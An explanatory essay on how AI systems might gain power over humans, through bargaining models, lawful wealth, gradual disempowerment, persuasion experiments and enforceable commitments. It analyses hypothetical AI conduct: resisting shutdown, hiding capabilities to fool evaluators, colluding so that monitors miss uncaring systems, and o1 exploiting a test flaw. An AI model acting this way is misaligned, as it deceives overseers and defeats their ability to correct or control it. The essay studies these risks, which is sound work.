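Saklakov concludes that almost any misaligned AI would have reason to seize control, based on a theorem that, for most possible goals, an AI's best plan avoids shutdown. But by his own figures, the patient AI wouldn't fight if the penalty for fighting were 50. Carlsmith responds to this kind of argument with an analogy from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but manufacturers still make working cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Developers don't pick an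 AI's goals at random either, though Carlsmith regards it as an open question whether they can shape those goals well enough.

In Saklakov's model, an aligned AI never fights, but only because he represents alignment as an enormous penalty for fighting. His result also requires humans to know the AI's incentives, which is doubtful because, as he argues, checking them may require more computation than anyone could carry out.

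If humans can't tell whether an AI is peaceful, they have to guess. Suppose living with a peaceful AI is worth 10 to them, a takeover is worth −100, and shutting the AI down is worth 0. They do better to shut it down if they think the chance of a takeover is above about 9%. They might therefore shut down an AI that would never have attacked, because it couldn't prove this. If the AI expected that, it would have more reason to fight.

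## What would humans get from a peace with an AI that no longer needs them?

Humans might avoid a war with a powerful AI and still get very little from the peace. Bargaining guarantees a side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, so the village that gave half its harvest to a stronger army could end up poorer than before the army came. Mohseni asks whether AI could put humans in the same position. Most research on bargaining between humans and AI compares peace with war, but he compares peace with the world before AI, which he calls the *baseline*.

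Mohseni argues against the hope that humans and AI will keep benefiting each other whatever the AI cares about. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people may still find well-paid work even if AI is better at every task, because the amount of AI is limited. The economist Robin Hanson would rely on laws that all sides accept, with humans living on income from what they own. Mohseni says such arrangements can work while humans have leverage, but fail once AI neither needs humans nor has much to fear from them.

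### What an AI would pay for human help

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. The outcome depends mainly on four quantities:

- The AI's *independence* is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without humans. At 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
- The *cost humans can impose* is what the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full human help.
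- The AI's *care* is the weight it gives to human welfare rather than to its own goal, from 0 to 1.
- The *baseline share* is the share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.

If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, the baseline share is 0.25. Suppose humans need a share of at least 0.2 to keep up the work and institutions the AI relies on, and the AI does not care about humans.

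An AI with an independence of 0.6 could produce 0.6 by itself. With human help it produces 1, so it will give humans up to 0.4 for that help. Humans would have 0.25 without the AI, so any share between 0.25 and 0.4 leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. If independence rises to 0.8, the AI will give at most 0.2, which is less than humans would have without it. Humans could close that gap only by threatening the AI with losses.

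| Independence | Most the AI would pay for human help | Cost humans must be able to impose to get more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | More than 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | More than 0.25 |

An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them better off than before only if the share they need is smaller than what the AI would lose without their help plus what they could make it lose in a conflict. If humans get that share only by threats, the AI would be better off without them. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, though the peace may last as long as the threat remains.

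Greater capability doesn't reduce the share of output an AI will give up for help it still needs. An AI that became a thousand times as productive but still lost 40% of its output without humans would still offer them up to 40%. The danger is that a more capable AI will probably also be more independent and harder to hurt, which Mohseni assumes but doesn't prove.

Humans may also fail to get a good deal when one is available. At an independence of 0.6, they would get nearly 0.4 if they had all the bargaining power. Since each unit goes four times as far, that would give them about 1.6 times what they had before AI. If the AI had all the bargaining power, perhaps because it could wait longer or commit itself to a final offer, it would give them only the 0.2 needed to keep them working. That would leave them with 0.8 times what they had before AI, but they would accept it if they would lose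 half their former welfare in a breakdown.

Mohseni ran the model with more than 16,000 combinations of values. A deal that would benefit both sides was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining with an uncaring AI produced one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts, but they show that humans can lose out because of weak bargaining power long before the AI stops needing them.

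### Useful but replaceable

Many economists would expect trade to protect humans because of *comparative advantage*. Even if one country makes everything more cheaply than another, both can gain if each concentrates on what it is relatively good at. charlesd353 argues in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* that comparative advantage alone won't guarantee that humans flourish.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The theory assumes that both traders go on existing and keep what they own. It shows that trading with someone is better than ignoring them, but taking their land may be better still. If a field feeds a worker whose labour is worth 10 to an AI, but would be worth 50 covered in solar panels, the AI gains by taking the field. Smith himself makes an exception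 for cases where energy that could keep humans alive would earn more by running computers.

Horses kept their comparative advantage in some tasks after tractors and cars arrived, but most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared. Mohseni also mentions a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that lost its mitochondria once it had another way to do their essential work. Horses and mitochondria had no say in what happened to them, so they are imperfect models for people who can vote, strike or fight. But both cases show that a long partnership does not by itself protect a partner that is no longer needed.

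Barnett expects AI to settle with humans, but in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) warns that artificial general intelligence could push wages below what people need to live on, even though average wages have risen through two centuries of automation. If he is right, most people would need to live on property or public support, so their peace with AI would depend on keeping what they owned.

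Competition can raise or lower what humans get for their help. Several AI systems competing for that help would raise the human share, but never above what the help is worth to the AIs. If several groups of humans can supply the same thing, they will undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement point. A group with sole control of something the AI needs, such as advanced chips, can do much better.

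In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs a care level of 0.81 to stay above theirs when independence is only 0.5. Mohseni assumes that ordinary people bargain from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict. Without those two assumptions, they would also need no care at an independence of 0.5. Governments that want to keep leverage by controlling chips should therefore ask who will share in the proceeds.

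Nobody knows when AI could do without people. It would have to run and repair its own power stations, mines and chip factories, which no current system can do. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thought AI would more likely than not reach this point within ten years, but called it a late milestone. She suggested watching how many people a population of AI systems would need, and whether those people would need expertise or could just follow an AI's directions. Mohseni's results suggest that the second question matters a great deal. People who only follow directions are easy to replace, so they could lose their bargaining power while the AI still depended on human labor.

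### How much care is enough?

A fully independent AI that humans can't hurt loses something with every unit of resources it leaves them, so it leaves them nothing unless it cares about them. If it also has all the bargaining power, Mohseni shows that humans are better off than before only if its care is greater than

*k* / (*k* + *m*).

Here *k* is how much of its own goal the AI achieves with one unit of resources, and *m* is how much human welfare would rise per extra unit of resources at the baseline share. In the example, *m* is about 1.47.

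| The AI's capability (*k*) | Care needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.986 |
| 1,000 | 0.9985 |

The better the AI gets at turning resources into whatever it wants, the more it gives up by leaving a quarter of them to humans, and the more it has to care about humans to do so. Giving humans more bargaining power lowers these figures somewhat, but they still approach 1. The exact numbers mean little because they change with the units used for the two sides' payoffs. But in any fixed units, the requirement approaches perfect alignment as long as *k* keeps growing relative to *m*.

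The AI also has to care about the right thing. Suppose its training gives it a care of 0.9 for a measure of human welfare, such as approval ratings, but real welfare makes up only half of the measure and the rest never changes. The AI will then bargain as if its care for humans were 0.82.

People may want to be able to correct an AI as well as to live comfortably. In a version of the model where they do, an AI with full bargaining power accepts correction only if it cares about them enough. Suppose people give control a fifth of the weight in their welfare, the AI's goal is worth 0.8 to it, and people with full control would correct it half the time. The AI's care must then be at least 0.67. If they would always correct it, its care must be at least 0.8, because the AI loses more under effective oversight. This requirement doesn't grow with capability, so it applies even to an AI with modest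 goals.

### Stopping before it is too late

If humans expect a bad deal from a more capable AI, they may stop developing it. Suppose stopping now leaves humans with 50 and the AI with 50. Continuing would produce a total of 1,000, but the AI would then be strong enough to give humans only 10, so they stop. Both sides would prefer to continue and split the total, with 60 for humans and 940 for the AI, but the AI would have to make its promise of 60 believable now, while humans can still stop development.

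A moderately caring AI can make this problem worse. Mohseni worked through an example where the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, for many possible levels of later independence and bargaining power. With an uncaring AI, in 65% of cases humans stopped even though both sides could have gained by going on. The share rose to 86% at a care of 0.8, because the AI already treated humans very well and so they had more to lose. It fell to 43% at a care of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

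Humans also need to know how capable the AI is before they can decide whether to shut it down. Suppose living with a weak AI is worth 10 to them, a capable AI that cares about them is worth 50, and a capable one that doesn't is worth −200. If 40% of capable systems don't care, a capable AI is worth −50 on average, so humans will shut down any AI they know to be capable. An AI that values continuing to run at 10, and has a 70% chance of fooling the evaluators, will hide its abilities if it loses less than 7 by doing so.

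This gives caring and uncaring systems the same reason to hide their capability, so catching one doing so doesn't reveal its intentions. With these numbers, humans will keep trusting apparently weak systems as long as no more than 22% of all systems are highly capable. If 10% are, humans' average payoff falls to 5.5, from 9 with honest systems. Mohseni concludes that the decision to stop shouldn't depend on capability alone. A better rule would need a way to test whether an AI cares about humans, and nobody can yet do that reliably.

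### Caring systems may lose ground

An AI that gives resources to humans has less left for its own growth. Suppose a caring variant leaves humans 25% of its resources and an uncaring one leaves them nothing. If both grow in proportion to what they keep, the uncaring variant will spread unless penalties take more than 25% of its resources. Monitors who catch it 60% of the time and take half its resources remove 30% on average, which is enough to stop it from spreading. If they catch it only 40% of the time, they remove 20% on average, and it spreads.

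The danger is greater if AI systems monitor one another. If uncaring systems don't report each other, detection gets worse as they multiply. With the same numbers and a detection rate that starts at 60%, uncaring systems die out if they make up less than a sixth of the population but take over if they make up more.

One well-aligned AI would not be enough either. Every AI that cares about humans would prefer that another AI support them. If even one AI with resources cares too little, it keeps what it has while the others give theirs away. Mohseni shows that its share of the economy then grows, which eventually brings humans down to their baseline or below.

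This is a good reason to keep checking AI systems after their release, but the comparison with natural selection isn't exact. Companies decide which systems to copy, and customers can stop using one that treats them badly. Mohseni counts both as penalties and accepts that the process may look more like domestication. The model is most worrying for a period when AI systems own resources and copy themselves without anyone's permission.

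### Could an AI have enough?

The claim that care must become nearly perfect depends on *insatiable goals*, meaning that as the AI grows more capable, each extra unit of resources becomes more valuable to it relative to what humans would gain from that unit. When Mohseni reran the model with goals whose value didn't grow with capability, no combination required care of 0.9 or more. For AI systems with high independence, strong bargaining power and the ability to do humans a lot of harm, the typical requirement fell from 0.98 to 0.51.

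MIRI's essay gives several reasons to doubt that AI will be easily satisfied. A company whose AI was satisfied with one solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build a different one. Training on harder problems rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model found that the program it was supposed to attack hadn't started, so it used a flaw in the test system to start a new copy and obtain the answer. Even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to save itself work.

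The o1 case is good evidence of persistence but weak evidence of insatiable goals, because a system can pursue a limited task by every available means and seek nothing more once it has finished. The commercial argument is stronger, because companies will keep looking for new profitable uses for their systems, but it doesn't show that every such system will seek unlimited resources for itself.

An AI with limited wants might also leave humans alone. The partnership would be over, but humans would be no worse off than before AI, as long as the AI didn't want their land, energy or materials. It could take these without violence by outbidding humans for them.

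### Could humans live well on 0.01%?

Barnett has suggested that humans might be well off with as little as 0.01% of the world's resources, though he didn't offer this as his best estimate. In Mohseni's terms, this would be a baseline share of 0.0001. If humans could reduce a fully independent AI's output by more than 0.01%, there would be a deal that the AI would accept and that would leave humans better off than before, though whether they got it would depend on their bargaining power. Much less care from the AI would also be enough. At a capability of 100, it would need a care of only about 0.03, compared with 0.986 when humans needed a quarter of everything.

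Critics replied that 0.01% of what exists today would be far too small. It would give humanity land about the size of Connecticut. Even at Bangladesh's population density, about 1,300 per square kilometre, people would occupy roughly 6% of the world's habitable land. Farming alone now takes up 44% of that land, and people use almost all the raw materials they produce.

Humans could get a small share of a vastly larger economy. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 220,000 times the energy that reaches Earth. If the economy grew 10,000 times larger, 0.01% of it would equal everything humans have now. Growing that much would take about 13 years if the economy doubled every year, but more than 300 years at 3% a year.

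Until then, humans would need much more than 0.01%, just when an expanding AI could make the most use of the resources. Suppose the AI's economy doubles every year. If it leaves humans half of today's resources, it starts with half as much and reaches every later size a year late. Leaving them 6% would delay it by about a month. That is a short delay over a long future, but an AI that didn't care about humans would accept it only if a fight would set it back further. The critics doubt that humans could threaten to do that much damage to an AI that had spread its systems widely, and think killing everyone might set it back less than supporting them.

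The delay would matter most to AI systems in competition with one another. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers several AI systems that are racing to build industry and can't coordinate. A system that had to spend a substantial part of its resources on keeping humans alive might fall behind the rest. Mohseni's single AI doesn't face that pressure, so his model may be too optimistic here. But Redwood Research argues that impatience alone makes takeover less likely, since an impatient AI gains less from a distant future and is more willing to accept a deal.

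A large economy also doesn't give an AI a reason to share. Yudkowsky compares sparing Earth's sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, for $77. He could easily afford it, but he would still need a reason to pay. MIRI's essay estimates that 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight on Earth, would keep every human body running if something wanted to do so. Slight care for people might therefore be enough to keep them alive, but an AI might instead have a slight preference for turning Earth into something else.

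### Better off than what?

The baseline is an average, so most people could lose while humanity as a whole gained. If 5% of people had twelve times their former income and the other 95% had half of theirs, the average would still be higher than before. Most people may also depend on the goodwill of other humans, because if AI remains a tool, the stronger side is whoever controls it.

That goodwill might be enough to prevent poverty. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* suggests that even if only the United States became enormously rich through AI, the small share of wealthy Americans who care about people abroad might be able to end material poverty. The main danger it describes is a static society in which today's imbalances of power become permanent. People in such a world might be above the baseline in what they consume but have lost any chance to change their position.

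Someone deciding whether to build a powerful AI should compare the likely outcome with the baseline, the world before AI. Once the AI exists, that world is no longer available, so humans deciding whether to accept its terms have to compare them with the disagreement point, which is what they would get without a deal. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AI, considers a case in which an AI demands 99.9% of the reachable universe and offers humans the rest. Even if humans had one chance in a thousand of winning everything, they would do no better on average by fighting, and they would very probably end up with nothing. The proposal recommends taking the deal, but acknowledges that if humans had to accept it, alignment would already have failed catastrophically.

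## When is a takeover without violence still domination?

AI systems could gain control of the world without threatening anyone. They might buy what they wanted, take over decisions as people came to rely on them, or persuade people to transfer power. Any of these could leave everyone alive, well fed and, for a time, satisfied. But people would still be fully dominated if they lost every means of resisting.

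AI can gain power without humans losing any. For example, an AI could run a country's power grid under officials who could replace it the following year. Bales treats AI gaining power and humans losing it as separate, and asks what must be true for the first to lead to the second.

### Getting rich within the law

Barnett suggests that instead of taking over violently, an AI that wanted paperclips could take an ordinary job and buy paperclips with its wages. Very capable AIs would earn far more than people and might end up with most of the world's wealth. Humans would live on investments, welfare and the few jobs, such as childcare, where customers prefer a person.

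Barnett thinks a violent loss of human power would be bad but a peaceful one would probably be good, or at least neutral. In the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, he imagined robots that behaved and felt exactly as humans do but had silicon bodies. If they lawfully acquired most of the world's wealth, he saw no more reason to object than if a group of humans had done so.

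AI systems could come to own most of the world's capital without anyone stealing anything, even as humans keep getting richer. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of the capital and increase it by 30% a year, while humans increase theirs by 5% a year. After about 35 years, the AI systems own 95% of the capital, and humans have more than five times the wealth they started with.

Barnett's critics replied that a lawful and peaceful change can still be involuntary. For example, AI systems might buy farmland from willing sellers and use it for something else, leaving other people unable to afford food without their having agreed to any of it. Barnett thinks AI will create so much wealth that it will be easy to provide for everyone. In a more extreme example, AI systems get politicians to legalise the heat from their factories, then build so many on the sea floor that the oceans boil. Barnett said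 he would count this as violent, and as unlawful if it involved bribery. His critic answered that nobody calls coal companies violent for causing floods, and that the AI systems could use legal lobbying instead of bribery.

The enclosure of common land in England was largely lawful and peaceful, but many of the people it affected had no say. Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts, most of them between 1750 and 1850. The owners of about three-quarters of the land by value could usually get an act passed even if the other owners objected. Cottagers who had grazed a cow on the common by custom often had no legal title, so nobody needed their consent. The law gave them little protection because rich landowners could easily change it.

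Humans might hope to keep control by owning the companies that use AI. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes humanity in this scenario as a rentier class that contributes little or nothing but collects most of the profits. The paper argues that this outcome is possible but unlikely to happen by default in a competitive AI economy.

### Wealth on one side, votes on the other

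Barnett's critics warned that governments would want to seize the wealth of AI systems that owned 95% of the world's capital but had no vote. The more capital the AI systems own, the more humans could gain by seizing it. Suppose the world's capital is worth 100 and humans own 5. If humans seized the rest but destroyed half of it in doing so, they would end up with 52.5. If they destroyed nine-tenths of it, they would still have 14.5, nearly three times what they started with.

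A tax would reduce the temptation but not remove it. If capital earns the same return whoever owns it, taxing the AI systems' income at 20% would give humans 24% of all capital income. Humans would still do better by seizing the AI systems' capital, as long as they destroyed less than four-fifths of it. And a parliament could promise to keep the tax at 20%, but it couldn't bind later parliaments.

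If the AI systems expected a 10% chance each year of an attempt to seize their assets, they would expect a 65% chance of at least one attempt within ten years. They could try to prevent this by funding political parties, moving their assets abroad, buying newspapers or supplying the machines that the police use. Much of this might be legal, but it would make human votes count for less.

Voters who saw this happening would have a reason to seize AI property quickly, because they might soon be unable to. The AI systems could expect that and would have a reason to move first. Both sides have a commitment problem, because humans can't promise that later voters will respect AI property, and AI systems can't promise not to turn their wealth into political power.

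Wealthy groups without political power have often lost their property. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled tens of thousands of Asians from Uganda, where they owned much of the country's commerce, and gave many of their businesses to soldiers and supporters. The economy suffered badly, but that didn't stop him. Unlike Uganda's Asians, who had no means of resisting, AI systems that ran most of the economy would have many.

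Refusing to let AI systems own property would avoid the conflict, but *Dos Capital* points out that this would make it very hard for them to do business. *AI rights for human safety* recommends giving them the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades over a long period, and both would gain much more from trade than from war. That would hold only while AI systems still gained a lot from dealing with humans. A right to sue also gives little protection against a legislature that changes the law.

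*Dos Capital* suggests that AI systems might later coordinate to take humans' wealth if humans weren't losing it fast enough, while still respecting one another's property. Barnett thinks they would be reluctant to rob a weak group, because newer systems will make each of them obsolete in turn, and none would want a rule that allowed others to rob it. He points out that societies don't usually rob their pensioners, who are also physically weak. But pensioners vote, and many have children in work. AI systems could also adopt a rule that protected obsolete AI systems but not humans.

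Giving AI systems the vote would not solve the problem for humans, because AI systems that could copy themselves would soon outvote them.

### When states and firms stop needing people

Humans might lose influence even if AI systems own nothing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence society deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because firms and governments need them. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which is one reason they have educated their citizens and given them political rights.

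If AI did most of the work, firms and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted. This could happen without any AI planning it. A company that let AI decide might outcompete one that waited for human approval. Fewer people would train for jobs that seemed about to disappear, which would make workers even easier to replace. As AI companies grew richer, they could lobby against rules that protected human jobs.

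Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also expect competition to push people into handing AI decisions they would rather keep. They argue that human decision-making is so slow that insisting on it would severely hold back growth, and that sooner or later someone would go faster without it. They expect this handover to be irreversible because AI abilities are growing much faster than human ones.

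Machines could also replace police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The government had police and soldiers ready, but local commanders held back. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments predict unrest and stop it before it has any effect.

Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Voters would still choose the politicians but have little effect on what the government did. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer than before but no longer direct the economy or the state. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

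Some remedies would move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for money, and it would no longer need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, countries whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is useful but doesn't show that democracy must fail. Norway has stayed democratic since it found large oil fields in 1969, but it was already a stable democracy, and its government still needs Norwegians to pay taxes and do most of the country's work.

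People might also resist long before they became powerless. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios including this one, notes that such accounts assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while humans lose influence. Mass unemployment could bring down governments or cut the spending that pays for new data centres. Such a crisis might give people a chance to stop the process, but it might also make them more willing to give an AI emergency powers.

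### Winning people over

AI systems could also gain control by convincing people that AIs should have it. One of Barnett's critics imagined an AI inventing an ideology so powerful that people would willingly starve to feed the robot economy. Barnett replied that in speculative cases like this, it is very hard to tell honest persuasion from propaganda.

Recent experiments give some idea of how persuasive AI already is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a persuader, without knowing whether it was an AI or a human, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something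 non-political.

| Human persuaders | Points gained by the humans, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They lost the second round even after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place.

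Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

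In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, most of these effects had faded. Among those who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

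These results don't show that an AI could change what a whole society believes. The participants had signed up for paid surveys, and each gave a stranger their attention for 15 minutes. Nobody argued the other side during the conversation, and the stakes were low. If an AI had one such conversation with every adult in Britain and the results carried over, opinion would still differ by about two points several months later. That might decide a close referendum, if people voted according to their changed attitudes, but it would not make people accept starvation.

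Repeated conversations might have a much larger effect. Suppose people talked to the AI every month, each conversation added 12.9 points, and the effect faded at a constant rate that left 15% after ten months. The total would build to about 74 points. That seems implausible, because people would presumably hear the same arguments again and become harder to persuade, but nobody has measured where the real figure lies between 2 and 74.

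Rival AI systems might also argue against each other, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build them could still bias the debate by deciding which positions their models will defend. An AI might also need to persuade only a few dozen officials or safety auditors, if they controlled its access to weapons or to more computing power. The experiments didn't test people like that, who would have expert knowledge and colleagues to consult.

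Persuasion can lead to real acceptance, and losing an argument is not domination. But if the AI also controls the information people would need to change their minds, its persuasion becomes closer to what Lukes described as power that works by shaping what people want.

### What humans could still do

The table below compares these three routes with a violent takeover and a bloodless coup, in which AI systems seize the computers that run the government, banks and armed forces. The entries are rough judgements about the typical situation soon after the AI systems gain control.

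| | Violent takeover | Bloodless coup | Lawful wealth | Gradual loss of influence | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | Almost none | Scattered weapons | Yes, while humans control the army | Little, once machines replace soldiers | Yes, but few want to |
| Withhold | Only what AI still needs | Only what AI still needs | Permits and public services, but little labour | Very little | Yes, but few want to |
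| Leave or find allies | Only if rival AI systems survive | Perhaps abroad or among rival AI systems | Yes, while AI owners compete | Little, if every country does the same | Yes, where opinion still differs |
| Organise | Almost none | In secret | Yes | Legal but ineffective | Yes, for those who disagree |
| Refuse? | No | No | One sale at a time | At a growing cost | Yes |
| Reverse the change? | No | Only if AI loses its grip | By law, at the risk of conflict | Early on, but probably not later | Yes, if enough people change their minds |
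| Rebuild? | Very unlikely | Possible, with time or outside help | Yes, while they can afford land and energy | Slowly, as skills disappear | Yes |

A bloodless coup by an AI would be far better for people than a massacre, but it could take away nearly as much of their power. They would still have their skills and families, so they might regain it if the AI made a mistake. Carthage was in a similar position after Rome disarmed it in 201 BC. An AI with good surveillance could watch for signs of recovery more closely than Rome did, and might never stop watching.

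If AIs gain power through lawful wealth, humans have the most ways to act at first, but they might have to seize property and risk a conflict to reverse it. If AIs gain power gradually, humans may never have a clear moment to resist, as in Fearon's model of small concessions. By the time they wanted to reverse it, they might have to train a generation of engineers, judges and soldiers while still relying on AI for food and electricity.

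Persuasion is different because it changes what people want before it changes what they can do. People who came to regret trusting an AI could still act on that regret, unless it had already persuaded them to hand over the police, the power stations and the right to build new AI systems.

The routes would probably overlap. AI systems could spend their wealth on persuasion, and the people they persuaded could vote to give them more authority. Competition among AIs would make it easier for humans to find allies, but Growiec and Prettner think a single AI might eventually dominate, because software can copy itself onto all available hardware and small advantages could grow. A peaceful takeover would become full domination once humans could no longer refuse, reverse the change or rebuild their strength, even if they had agreed to every step.

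### A handover that people choose

People may also have good reasons to give up power. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be kinder, wiser and much faster than humans. The essay compares this to voters handing power to elected representatives. It also suggests that giving political rights to digital minds, which could be extremely numerous, would be a liberal way to hand over power.

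The essay argues that a handover should wait until there is strong evidence that the AI systems aren't secretly pursuing other goals. The systems should also have stable preferences, a good record on smaller decisions such as running a company, and a willingness to revise their values. Humans should spend a period making major decisions in consultation with AI before they hand over all of them.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry that a handover would disenfranchise humans by arguing that keeping humans in charge might exclude a far larger number of digital minds. Humans could also keep control of resources near Earth while AI systems decided what to do with distant space. On some moral views, the quality of the decisions matters more than who makes them.

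The comparison with democracy is weakest on the most important point, which is that voters can remove their representatives. The essay's condition against "lock-in" requires AI systems to be willing to change their own values, which is different from humans being able to take power back. An AI might revise its values many times without ever deciding to give up control.

In 1933, Newfoundland was close to bankruptcy, and its legislature voted to suspend itself and let a commission appointed by Britain govern instead. Britain promised to restore self-government once Newfoundland could support itself and its people asked for it. In 1948 they had a free choice and voted by 52% to 48% to join Canada. There had been no referendum in 1933, so the handover was a poor example of informed consent, but it was not a takeover. Newfoundland could not have forced Britain to keep its promise, so its people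 got the choice back largely because Britain was willing to keep it.

An AI takeover is by definition irreversible by humans, so a handover they could cancel would not be one. If informed people chose an irrevocable handover and were happy with it, it would be odd to say that the AI had taken power by dominating them. But their grandchildren would live under a power they had never chosen and could not remove.

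Barnett compares the loss of human power to parents leaving the world to their children, which nobody considers a coup. Another commenter accepted that AI systems might have rights but thought their creators would still be responsible for how they turned out, as people would be for a nursery of babies certain to become very influential. He also worried that after a peaceful takeover, AI systems might decide, through legitimate procedures, that humans were using too many resources. They might then reduce humans' rights and finally their numbers, leaving a small population in something like a nature reserve. People who had endorsed the handover until then would be unable to withdraw their consent.

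## What could hold the stronger side to its promises?

Newfoundlanders got their choice back because Britain kept a promise they could not have enforced. A weaker side is safer if it, or somebody else, has the leverage to make the stronger side lose something by breaking its word. Leverage shrinks as the gap in power grows, and without it the weaker side depends on the stronger side's values. Good values could survive any gap, but the weaker side can't easily check whether the stronger side has them, and a mistake may be impossible to correct.

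### Outside guarantors

Civil wars provide the most direct evidence, because a settlement usually requires at least one side to give up its army. Barbara Walter studied the civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992. The two sides held formal peace talks in 51% of them, and 62% of the talks produced a signed agreement. But the two sides failed to carry out almost half of these agreements, so about 17% of the wars led to a settlement that both sides put into effect.

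Walter concluded that carrying out a peace agreement is harder than reaching one. Rebels who disarm and give up territory become easier to attack and less able to insist on the rest of the deal. Even if the government intends to keep its word when it signs, the rebels can't be sure it still will once they are weak. The settlement therefore creates a commitment problem, and many rebels return to fighting even though they would rather end the war.

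An outside power can protect both sides while they disarm. Walter found that talks almost always succeeded if a third party agreed to enforce or verify the terms, and almost always failed otherwise, regardless of the two sides' goals, ethnicity or ideology. Settlements also needed to guarantee each side some political, military or territorial power.

The guarantor's force can be small if the guarantor is willing to respond to an attack on it. In early 1980, about 1,300 Commonwealth troops monitored some 20,000 guerrillas waiting at assembly points in Zimbabwe for an election. These troops could not have defeated the Rhodesian army, but an attack on them would have brought Britain into the conflict. In Rwanda, where the government and rebels signed a settlement in 1993, the United Nations sent about 2,500 peacekeepers. But when extremists began killing Tutsi civilians in April 1994 and murdered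 ten Belgian peacekeepers, the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270.

Guarantees may seem more effective than they are if outsiders prefer to guarantee settlements that would have held anyway. Walter found surprisingly few links between guarantees and other conditions that favour peace, which weakens this objection, though she could check only the conditions she had measured. Her result also covers only whether the two sides carried out their agreement. Studies of how long peace lasts afterwards disagree about whether peacekeepers help.

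A guarantor can protect a side that has no weapons, so the imbalance between the two parties can be very large. But the guarantor must be able to hurt the stronger party. Suppose the stronger party would gain 20 by breaking its promise and lose 100 if the guarantor intervened. It will keep its promise if it thinks intervention is more than 20% likely. If it becomes so strong that it would lose only 15, even certain intervention won't deter it. Humans facing an AI more powerful than every government could find a guarantor only among other AI systems, and they would have to trust that guarantor too.

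### Institutions that the strong build

In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry asked why the winners of great wars sometimes limit their own power. A state that has just won is unusually strong but can expect its lead to shrink. It can use its advantage at once, or give up some in return for rules that will still suit it when it is weaker. Other states have more reason to accept the rules if the leader follows them too. Ikenberry compared the settlements after 1815, 1919 and 1945, and thought the United States took this strategy furthest after 1945, through NATO and the new economic institutions. He argued that democracies can make such commitments more convincingly, because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials.

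NATO outlived the Soviet Union, and America's allies did not form a coalition against the United States when it became the only superpower. This fits Ikenberry's theory, although the allies may have seen no danger in a friendly country across an ocean.

The main objection is that a leading state can abandon the institutions it built. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, a promise at the centre of the post-war monetary system, without consulting his allies. In March 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on Canada despite a trade agreement he had signed in his first term. But two days after the tariffs took effect, he exempted goods that met the agreement's rules. The agreement didn't prevent the tariffs, but it seems to have influenced which goods they applied to.

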